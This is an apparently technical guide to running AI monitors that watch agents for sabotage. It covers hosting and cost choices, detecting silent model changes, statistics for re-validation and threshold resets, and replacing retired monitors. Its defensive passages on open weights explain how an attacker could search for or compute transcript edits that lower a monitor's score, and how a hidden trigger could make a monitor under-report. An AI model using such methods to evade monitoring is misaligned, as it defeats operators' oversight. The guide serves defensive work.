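An operator can call a closed model by its snapshot name, call an open-weight model on a host's shared service, have a host run an open-weight model on reserved servers, or run one on their own hardware.

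| | Closed snapshot | Dedicated deployment | Open weights on a shared host | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Vendor decides | Host decides, often later than on its shared service | Host decides, sometimes with days of notice | Operator decides |
| Weights | Vendor promises not to change them | Operator chooses the version, host loads it | Host may quantize or redirect | Operator holds the files |
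| Serving stack | Vendor controls it | Host controls it, within the contract | Host controls it | Operator controls it |
| Proof of sameness | Change tests | Comparison with reference weights, attestation if offered | Comparison with reference weights | File hashes and exact replay |
| Cost | Per token | Per hour, busy or idle | Per token | Per hour, plus staff |
| Choice of model | Vendor's current models | Host's list | Host's shorter list | Any open-weight model that fits |

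An operator who uses open weights on a shared host doesn't control the serving stack, and the host may drop the model sooner than a closed vendor would. According to its changelog, Together AI removed Llama 3.3 70B Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 from its shared service on October 22, 2026. If "0731" in the second name means July 31, customers lost that model 83 days after that date. The replacement Together AI suggested had been on the service for four days.

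Both models stayed available on dedicated endpoints, but the dedicated version of Llama has no "Turbo" in its name. The serving may therefore have changed, so an operator who moved there should recheck the threshold. Operators couldn't stay on the shared service, and Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* (2026) says that support staff usually can't restore a deprecated model for one customer. The removals didn't affect anyone who ran their own copy.

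Shared hosts also tend to serve models at low precision. Of the six models that Together AI added to its shared service between October 15 and November 5, 2026, five run in NVFP4, the 4-bit format that changed the most decisions in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests. The host doesn't always lower the precision itself, since at least one of these models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, is published in the same format that Together AI serves.

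An operator who uses an open-weights monitor on a shared host can move it to their own machine when the host withdraws it, provided they downloaded and hashed the files when they first validated the monitor. They would then have to recheck only the error rates.

### Open-weight models made for classification

Several developers publish models meant for labeling text instead of chatting. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 or 120 billion parameters, checks whether a text violates a policy the operator has written. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma mainly check conversations for categories of harmful content, such as violence or hate speech.

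None of these models was built mainly to detect a programming agent quietly sabotaging a task. A model that accepts a written policy is the easiest to adapt, because the operator can describe the suspicious behavior in the policy. But gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in text before it answers, so there are more points at which rounding can change the result. A general open-weight model with a monitoring prompt may work just as well, and finding out which is better requires testing them on labeled transcripts.

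vLLM's list of models tested for batch invariance includes gpt-oss, several sizes of Qwen3 and the Granite 3.1 models, but not the classifiers that developers made from these families. Those will probably behave like their relatives, and the operator can confirm it with a few hundred repeated requests.

### The cost of a million checks a month

Suppose a monitor makes one million checks a month at 2,000 tokens each. If it answers with only a score, about 1,990 of those tokens are input and 10 are output. On a service that charges per token, the monthly bill in dollars is

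B = 1,990 · p_in + 10 · p_out

where p_in and p_out are the prices per million input and output tokens. A rented machine that runs day and night costs its hourly price times 730. The two options therefore cost the same when the machine's hourly price is B / 730.

The table uses Together AI's prices from October 2026. Its last two columns are for a monitor that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

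| Model on the shared service | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Monthly bill, score only | Break-even price per hour | Monthly bill with reasoning | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $305 | $0.42 | $750 | $1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | $0.30 / $1.20 | $609 | $0.83 | $1,500 | $2.05 |
| Muse Spark Open | $1.25 / $4.25 | $2,530 | $3.47 | $5,500 | $7.53 |
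| Kimi K3 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $6,120 | $8.38 | $18,000 | $24.66 |

If an operator wants just a score, renting a machine to run the cheapest model would save money only if the machine cost less than 42 cents an hour, which is very unlikely for a data-center GPU. The break-even prices for the two expensive models are higher, but those models need several GPUs. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 408 GB at 4 bits each. An H200 has about 140 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill nearly three of them.

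Caching lowers the shared service's bill further. If the monitor's standing instructions make up half of each request and the host charges its cached rate for them, the bill for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls from $609 to $315. Closed vendors also charge per token, so the same formula applies with their prices.

The shared service is cheap because its GPUs stay busy, while the operator's own GPU would be mostly idle. In LMSYS's tests, an H200 running Qwen3-8B in deterministic mode took 44 seconds for 256 requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. A million checks of this size would take 48 hours, or 7% of the month, compared with 38 hours without deterministic mode. The GPU would otherwise be idle for those extra ten hours, so determinism adds nothing to the cost of renting it for the whole month. The slowdown starts to cost money only near 15 million checks a month, when the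 GPU is busy around the clock.

Renting an H200 costs much less if the checks can wait. An operator who collects transcripts and scores them in batches needs it for only about 48 hours a month, so renting is cheaper than the $750 bill for the cheapest model at any price below about $16 an hour. But the agents will have finished their work before anyone checks it, so batch scoring suits audits better than blocking dangerous actions.

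The shared service has the advantage that its models are probably much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. But the comparison makes renting look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out staff time and a spare machine. A monitor that has to approve each action can't be offline for a day while someone replaces a failed GPU, so it needs a second machine, which doubles the rent. For a single small monitor, an engineer's time on upkeep could easily cost more than the hardware.

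### The best case for each side

A good closed vendor keeps the monitor running for the operator. Its engineers replace failed machines, repair security flaws and watch for outages at night. A vendor can also have a very good record of keeping its models unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, detected no changes at OpenAI. Closed vendors' most capable models can't be downloaded, so an operator who needs the best possible detection may have no alternative.

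That last advantage matters less for a trusted monitor, because the choice is between an older closed model, which its vendor may soon retire, and an open-weight model of similar strength. A pinned endpoint therefore works best for an operator who plans to replace the monitor every few months anyway and has labeled transcripts to validate each replacement.

No vendor can retire a self-hosted monitor, redirect its requests or withdraw a setting, so its test results can accumulate for years. The operator can keep using a temperature of zero, which newer Claude models reject. vLLM can return logprobs for the whole vocabulary, while most hosts list only 20 candidates, so the operator can always see the exact probability of every possible score. Testing is also free once the machine is running. An operator who already has GPUs and engineers, or who has to answer to an auditor years later, has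 strong reasons to self-host.

### Can a local copy be kept fixed forever?

Open weights let an operator keep the model file unchanged, but keeping the monitor fixed also requires a machine that runs the file in the same way.

Hardware fails, and after some years the same type of GPU may be hard to buy. A new type needs a newer driver and often a newer engine, so one broken part can force several serving changes at once. New engines may also stop supporting old models. vLLM already classes some quantization methods as deprecated and does not load them unless the operator sets an option. A monitor stored in one of those formats could fail to start after an update, and a later version might remove the option. Operators can delay these changes by buying spare GPUs of the same type while they are still sold.

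Security patches are harder to put off than other updates. A monitor reads text that a hostile agent may have written, so a flaw in the inference engine that such text can trigger is a serious risk. An operator can reduce the risk by cutting the server off from the internet and letting it return only a score, but some flaws can only be fixed by a new version of the engine, which may change the monitor's scores. The operator should still patch, then rerun the stored tests to see how much the scores moved.

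An organization that runs a model on its own hardware can also withdraw it. Duke University's technology office disabled its self-hosted Mistral model on May 29, 2026. Duke OIT's *The on-prem model of Mistral is no longer available* (2026), a notice dated two days earlier, explains that hardly anyone used the model and that the GPU was going back to the university's shared computing cluster. Commercial vendors give the same reasons. If the notice was the first warning, users had less time than OpenAI gives customers of its preview models.

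A safety team that relies on its employer's shared GPUs is in much the same position as Duke's users, because a monitor that few people call looks like a waste of hardware. The team should get a written commitment to keep the machine available, as it would from an outside vendor, and store its own copy of the model files and the container. To set up the same model elsewhere, a Duke user needed to know exactly which Mistral version the university had been running, and anyone who had only used the local address would have had to guess.

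Freezing a monitor also preserves its flaws. If the developer's training left a blind spot, or somebody planted a hidden trigger that makes the model give low scores, the file hashes will still match. They show only that the file is the one the operator tested, and the tests may have missed the flaw. A closed vendor that discovers such a flaw can repair it for all its customers, although it would normally do so in a new snapshot.

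Public weights make a monitor's blind spots easier to find. Anyone can download the monitor and try millions of variations of a transcript until one gets a low score, without the operator seeing the attempts. An attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text lower the score fastest. With a closed endpoint, they would have to send every attempt to the vendor, who can limit and log the requests. Freezing the monitor makes this worse, because a trick that works once keeps working until the operator changes something.

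Operators can make the attack harder by keeping the model's identity, the monitoring prompt and the threshold secret, or by fine-tuning the model on private examples. The operator still fully controls a fine-tuned copy, and nobody else has its exact weights. Attacks found on the public version may still work on the fine-tuned copy, so the operator should try some of them before relying on it.

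## Re-validating a changed monitor and replacing a retired one

A change test can show that an endpoint's outputs have shifted, but not whether the monitor has become less accurate. To find out, the operator has to re-validate the monitor, which means measuring its error rates again on transcripts that people have labeled. With a stored set of such transcripts, this can take as little as a day. Replacing a monitor takes weeks, so the operator should do much of the work before the vendor announces a retirement.

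### What to do after a change alarm

1. Confirm the alarm with a fresh set of probes, because the answers that triggered it may have been unusual by chance. Check the returned model name and the vendor's changelog too.
2. Decide whether to go on relying on the monitor in the meantime.
3. Rescore the stored labeled transcripts with the same instructions and settings as in the original validation.
4. Compare the new scores with the old ones, transcript by transcript, and work out both error rates.
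5. Keep the monitor, move its threshold or replace it.

Whether to suspend the monitor depends mostly on the likely cause. If the log shows that another model answered, the old evidence no longer applies, and the operator should stop relying on the monitor at once. If a serving change is more likely, the operator can usually keep the monitor running with a temporarily lower threshold. Suspending it only helps if something else takes its place, such as a second monitor, human approval of risky actions or a pause for the agents.

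Operators should decide the highest error rate they can accept before they see the new results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the tests show. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives this advice for judges (language models that grade other models' answers) and recommends re-validating them whenever the provider updates the model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, which scores text for categories such as violence, and warns that customers' rules that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

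### Why fewer alarms can be bad news

Suppose a monitor's scores for benign transcripts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its scores for suspicious transcripts do too, with the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. If scores are counted in standard deviations from the benign mean, the two rates are

false alarms = 1 − Φ(q)

detection = 1 − Φ(q − 3)

where q is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 75% detection.

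If a serving change then lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations and the operator leaves the threshold unchanged, the effect is the same as raising the threshold to 2.63. False alarms drop to about 0.4% and detection drops to about 65%.

The table shows what happens if the monitor reads 10,000 transcripts a week, of which 10 are suspicious.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 43 |
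| Suspicious transcripts caught | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| All alarms | 107 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 13% |
| Suspicious transcripts missed | 2.5 | 3.5 |

To the people who review the alarms, the monitor seems to have improved, because they have half as much work and an alarm is almost twice as likely to be real. Only the number of missed transcripts, which nobody sees, got worse.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a much larger change of this kind. They studied activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, and kept each probe and its threshold fixed while they updated the model it read. When they replaced version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, false alarms fell by about 95%, but detection of harmful prompts also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who watched only the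 number of false alarms would have thought the monitor had improved.

In the same example, suppose the operator temporarily lowers the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations as soon as the change alarm is confirmed. If the scores have fallen by 0.3, the monitor returns to a 1% false-alarm rate and 75% detection. If they haven't fallen, false alarms rise to about 2.1% and detection to about 83%. The operator risks about twice as many reviews for a few days, which is reasonable if a missed case could do serious harm.

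### How many transcripts the comparison needs

Suppose the operator kept the old detection rate but not the individual scores. The old and new results then have to be treated as independent samples. To have an 80% chance (power) of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

transcripts. For a fall from 75% to 65%, this gives about 330 suspicious transcripts in each group.

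Rescoring the same transcripts takes far fewer, because only those whose verdict flips provide evidence. If a share b used to raise an alarm and no longer does, and a share c does the opposite, the number needed is about

n = 7.85 · (b + c) / (b − c)²

If 12% of transcripts lose their alarm and 2% gain one, 110 transcripts are enough. The operator would expect about 13 lost alarms and two new ones. If the monitor hadn't changed, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

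| Change to detect | Comparison | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls from 75% to 65% | Independent samples | 330 suspicious, in each group |
| Detection falls from 75% to 65% | Same transcripts, 12% and 2% flip | 110 suspicious |
| Detection falls from 75% to 65% | Same transcripts, 20% and 10% flip | 240 suspicious |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.43% | Independent samples | 3,400 benign, in each group |
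| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.43% | Same transcripts, all flips one way | 1,400 benign |
| Average score falls by 0.3 standard deviations | Same transcripts, individual changes vary by 0.5 | about 25 of either kind |

The last row shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict discards. An operator can detect that the scores have moved by rescoring about 25 transcripts, though a batch that small can't measure the error rates. The operator can therefore start there and rescore the full set only if the average has changed or the ranking looks different.

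When one model replaces another, results on individual items often flip in both directions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. The average score on hard math problems rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but while GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17% of the problems, it was reliably worse on 6%. A replacement monitor could likewise have a higher detection rate and still miss a kind of sabotage that the old one caught, so the operator should read the transcripts whose verdicts flipped as well as count them.

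Some flips are only random variation between runs. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Scoring each transcript several times, both at the original validation and afterwards, reduces these errors.

A monitor may have changed even if the measured difference isn't statistically significant. If an operator rescores 110 suspicious transcripts and finds three lost alarms and two new ones, the best estimate is that detection fell by about one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise. The operator can keep the monitor if a 5-point fall would be acceptable, and otherwise needs more transcripts.

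### When moving the threshold is enough

In the example, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 2.03 restores both error rates exactly because all the scores moved by the same amount, so every suspicious transcript that used to outscore a benign one still does. Changing the threshold moves the cutoff but can't change the order in which the transcripts are ranked.

The next table compares the uniform shift with two changes that do alter the ranking. The AUC is the probability that a random suspicious transcript scores higher than a random benign one.

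| Change | False alarms / detection at the old threshold | Detection after resetting to 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 75% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.3 | 0.4% / 65% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Only suspicious scores fall by 0.3 | 1% / 65% | 65% | 0.972 |
| Benign scores spread 20% more widely | 2.6% / 75% | 58% | 0.973 |

If only the suspicious scores fall, the operator can restore 75% detection by lowering the threshold, but false alarms double to about 2.1%. If the benign scores spread out, raising the threshold brings false alarms back to 1% but lowers detection by 17 points. The AUC is a poor warning sign in both cases because it changes by only about 0.01.

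The AUC can stay almost the same while a monitor's false-alarm rate changes sharply, as Shire and Kim found in 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1% to 15%. Counting how many stored benign prompts now scored above the old threshold was a much better check. Across the many model layers they examined in the first group of updates, this count caught 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on the AUC caught 2%.

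Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of this repair. The reset didn't always restore detection. In the case where false alarms had reached 15%, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. On a second dataset, the same update lowered detection from 71% to 63%.

The operator can thus set a new threshold using only benign transcripts, which are easy to collect, but needs suspicious ones to find out what the monitor still catches. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) separates the two tasks in the same way. Its method converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate and 0.5 to a 0.1% rate. The software that acts on the scores can then keep its rules when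 the model changes. Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, but it needs only a score and a set of benign cases.

He also gives a rule for the number of benign cases. To know a false-alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value, the operator needs about

n = 4 / (r²p)

Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 transcripts. With only 1,000, the uncertainty is about 63% of the rate, so a threshold meant to give 1% could give between 0.4% and 1.6%. The fall in false alarms in the example is no larger than the error an operator might have made in the original calibration.

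The benign transcripts also have to resemble current traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold may miss its false-alarm target when benign traffic changes, even if the classifier stays the same. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of email filtering, gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate after such a change. If the old and new benign distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε, a threshold set for a rate of α gives at most α + ε. A distance of 2% could therefore raise a 1% rate to 3%. The paper recommends collecting fresh legitimate cases after every update. Stored cases worked about as well for Shire and Kim, but their prompts came from the same datasets before and after the update.

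### Changes that no threshold can repair

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on 348 machine learning research proposals. Each pair changed in a different way:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly a shift of the whole scale.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. No single adjustment can correct errors in opposite directions.
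- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so a person who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

When each judge selected the best 30% of proposals, the new version replaced 37% of the old version's selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this turnover was random, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice doesn't select exactly the same ones. The version change added 12 percentage points to the random turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

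They propose an audit of about 200 calls that asks three questions in a fixed order. An operator could adapt it to a monitor as follows:

| Question | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the monitor still tell cases apart? | More than half the scores are the same, or benign and suspicious scores barely differ | Don't use it |
| Has the ranking changed? | Old and new scores agree less than two runs of either version | Treat it as a new monitor and measure its error rates from scratch |
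| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of verdicts change, with the ranking intact | Set a new threshold |

The 50% limit in the first row suits judges that use the whole scale. A monitor can correctly give most harmless transcripts the lowest score, so its operator should compare the share with its value at validation. Zhang and Yang chose their limits by convention after seeing some of the data, and describe them as a proposal.

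A later test applied the audit to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 test proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and 12.5% of verdicts changed, so the audit recommended recalibration. That recommendation was right, but the small sample underestimated the change. On the larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of verdicts changed. After recalibration, 19% of verdicts still differed.

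### Replacing a monitor within 60 days

Anthropic's 60-day notice period leaves enough time to replace a monitor if the operator has already chosen a successor. Many customers don't start in time. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that, in the open-source applications it examined, four in five genuine migrations from retired models happened after the model was no longer available.

The vendor's recommended replacement is usually the wrong choice for a trusted monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027, and Anthropic recommends replacing it with Opus 5.5, which was two months old when the notice appeared. An operator who wants a Claude monitor at least a year old can switch only to Haiku 4.5 until February 5, when Opus 4.6 will also be old enough. Anthropic lists that same day as the earliest date it might retire Opus 4.6. An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware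 may be a safer successor, or at least a good backup.

A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as judges. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7 billion parameter model to its 4 billion parameter model brought a robust improvement.

The timetable below uses the dates for Opus 4.5.

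| When | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Before any notice | Chooses a successor, tests it on the labeled set and keeps individual scores from both models |
| November 23 (day 0) | Checks the retirement date for the platform in use and stops all other changes to the monitor |
| To November 30 (day 7) | Has the old monitor rescore the whole labeled set and a sample of recent traffic, several times, and archives the results |
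| To December 7 (day 14) | Adapts the instructions to the successor and sets a provisional threshold |
| December 8 to January 4 (days 15 to 42) | Runs both monitors on live traffic and has people review the disagreements |
| To January 11 (day 49) | Sets the final threshold, measures error rates on transcripts kept aside for this purpose and completes the case for trusting the successor |
| January 12 (day 50) | Switches to the successor and keeps the old monitor running as a check |
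| January 22 (day 60) | Loses access to the old monitor |

The parallel run in this case falls over the year-end holidays, when traffic may be unusual and reviewers may be away. The operator has some room for delay because there are ten days of overlap at the end.

Adapting the instructions can take longer than the week in the table. The company behind *Prompt Migration* (2025) needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, which would have used up the whole notice period. It cut that to a couple of weeks with a fixed routine of running the tests, correcting the prompts that failed and repeating until everything passed. The monitor's operator should adapt the prompt on one part of the labeled set and measure the error rates on another, because a prompt adjusted until it passes a test will look better on that test than it really is.

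The successor may also format its answers differently. On an instruction-following test, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when they ignored small differences in format. If a monitor adds an extra phrase around its score and the operator's software can't read the score, the software should count the transcript as unchecked.

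OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. A monitor's operator also has to compare what each one catches. People only have to label the transcripts on which the two monitors disagree to find the difference between them, because transcripts on which they agree add equally to both monitors' totals.

Suppose that over four weeks the successor alone flags 220 transcripts, nine of them malicious, and the old monitor alone flags 200, four of them malicious. The successor has caught five more malicious transcripts and raised 15 more false alarms (211 against 196). But nine against four is weak evidence that the successor is better at catching malicious transcripts, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the monitors were equally good. Live traffic rarely contains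 enough malicious cases to show which monitor is better, and the comparison can't reveal any that both missed. The operator should therefore add planted cases, in which an agent carries out a harmful side task on purpose.

During the parallel run, the old monitor's alarms should still determine which actions are blocked. If reviewers have time for up to twice as many false alarms, acting on an alarm from either monitor is safer.

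### What to archive and what to measure again

Once a hosted monitor is gone, the operator can't get another score from it, so the archive should hold more than seems necessary. For each transcript, it should include the full text, the monitor's instructions and settings, the score from every run, and the logprobs if the host provided them. The operator should keep the archive outside the vendor's platform, which may also be shut down. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard, where customers had run tests of their models.

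| Evidence | Does it carry over to a new monitor? |
|---|---|
| Labeled transcripts | Yes, if people and not the old monitor supplied the labels |
| Test procedures, error limits and review capacity | Yes |
| Archived scores of the old monitor | Yes, for comparison and for explaining past decisions |
| Threshold and error rates | No |
| Baseline for change tests | No |
| Evidence about training, limits and past behavior | No, because it describes another model |

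*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), written from a company's experience of replacing models about once a year, notes that the old model is a benchmark for acceptable quality. This is helpful for most products, but dangerous for a monitor if the operator treats the old monitor's verdicts as the correct answers. A successor would then be marked wrong for catching something the old monitor had missed.

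The labeled set can also be biased against the old monitor. If testers collected many of the suspicious transcripts because those transcripts had fooled the old monitor, almost any other model will do better on them. The operator should report results on those transcripts separately.

The case for trusting the new monitor takes the most work. The operator can reuse the questions asked about the old model, such as whether it is too weak to carry out a hidden plan or coordinate with the agent it watches, but has to test the new model to answer them.

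### Is freezing the wrong aim?

Critics of freezing a monitor can argue that the monitored model changes every few months, so a monitor that stays the same will eventually fall behind. Security teams have long worked on this assumption. Berlin observes that malicious behavior changes quickly while harmless behavior stays fairly stable, so teams constantly retrain their detectors to keep up with new threats.

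In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult math problems, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers, across three base models and three training methods. Some of the decline could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, so outdated training caused part of the decline.

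These judges graded math answers, and a monitor looking for sabotage may decline at a different rate. Shire and Kim's probes are a closer comparison because they stayed fixed while the model they watched changed, and some failed badly after a single update. But a monitor that reads text should be less sensitive to updates than a probe, which reads the model's internal values, and an update can rearrange those completely.

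The best argument for freezing a monitor is that it lets an operator explain a change in alarms. If alarms double in the week after a new agent arrives and the monitor hasn't changed, the cause is the agent or its tasks, but if the monitor also changed that week, the operator can't tell from the alarms alone which change caused the increase.

Li's test with labeled anchors weakens this argument, because it can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. But it needs enough anchors, rescored often enough. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth new item, Li's system never attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product on his main dataset. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it did so in 48 of 60 runs. A frozen monitor gives the same protection with less work, and the anchors are still useful for checking that it is frozen.

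But attribution doesn't show that the monitor is still good enough. Suppose alarms fall by half after a new agent arrives, and every anchor gets the same score as before. The new agent may be behaving better, or it may be doing the same harmful things in ways the monitor doesn't recognize. Rescoring old transcripts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the old agent wrote them all.

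Operators therefore need two test sets. One stays fixed and shows whether the monitor has changed. The other contains new transcripts from each new agent, including planted attacks, and shows whether the monitor can still catch that agent's misbehavior. Operators should run the second test before a new agent starts work, and again when its tools or tasks change substantially. Li notes that even the fixed set occasionally needs renewing, because people's idea of the correct label can change.

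If the second test goes badly, the operator should replace the monitor even though it works as it did on the first day. It helps to have the old monitor and a candidate replacement both score transcripts from the old and new agents. Suppose the old monitor detects 75% of the old agent's attacks and 60% of the new agent's, while the candidate detects 78% and 72%. The old monitor's detection rate is 15 points lower on the new agent, and switching would recover 12 of those points. The operator can then decide whether that gain justifies relying on a model with a shorter record.

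Fine-tuning the old monitor on the new agent's transcripts is a possible compromise. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older answers and then on newer ones performed more evenly across the two than judges trained on only one kind. A fine-tuned monitor has the same origin as the old one, and much of what the operator knows about its limits still applies. But its weights have changed, so the operator has to measure its error rates again and check that the training hasn't given it abilities the old one lacked.

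How long to keep a monitor frozen depends on how fast its detection rate falls with each new agent, and there is little published evidence on this for monitors of agents. An operator who runs the second test at every release will collect their own evidence. If detection drops by two points per release and the limit is a total drop of ten points, the monitor can be used for about five releases, as long as its vendor keeps it available.
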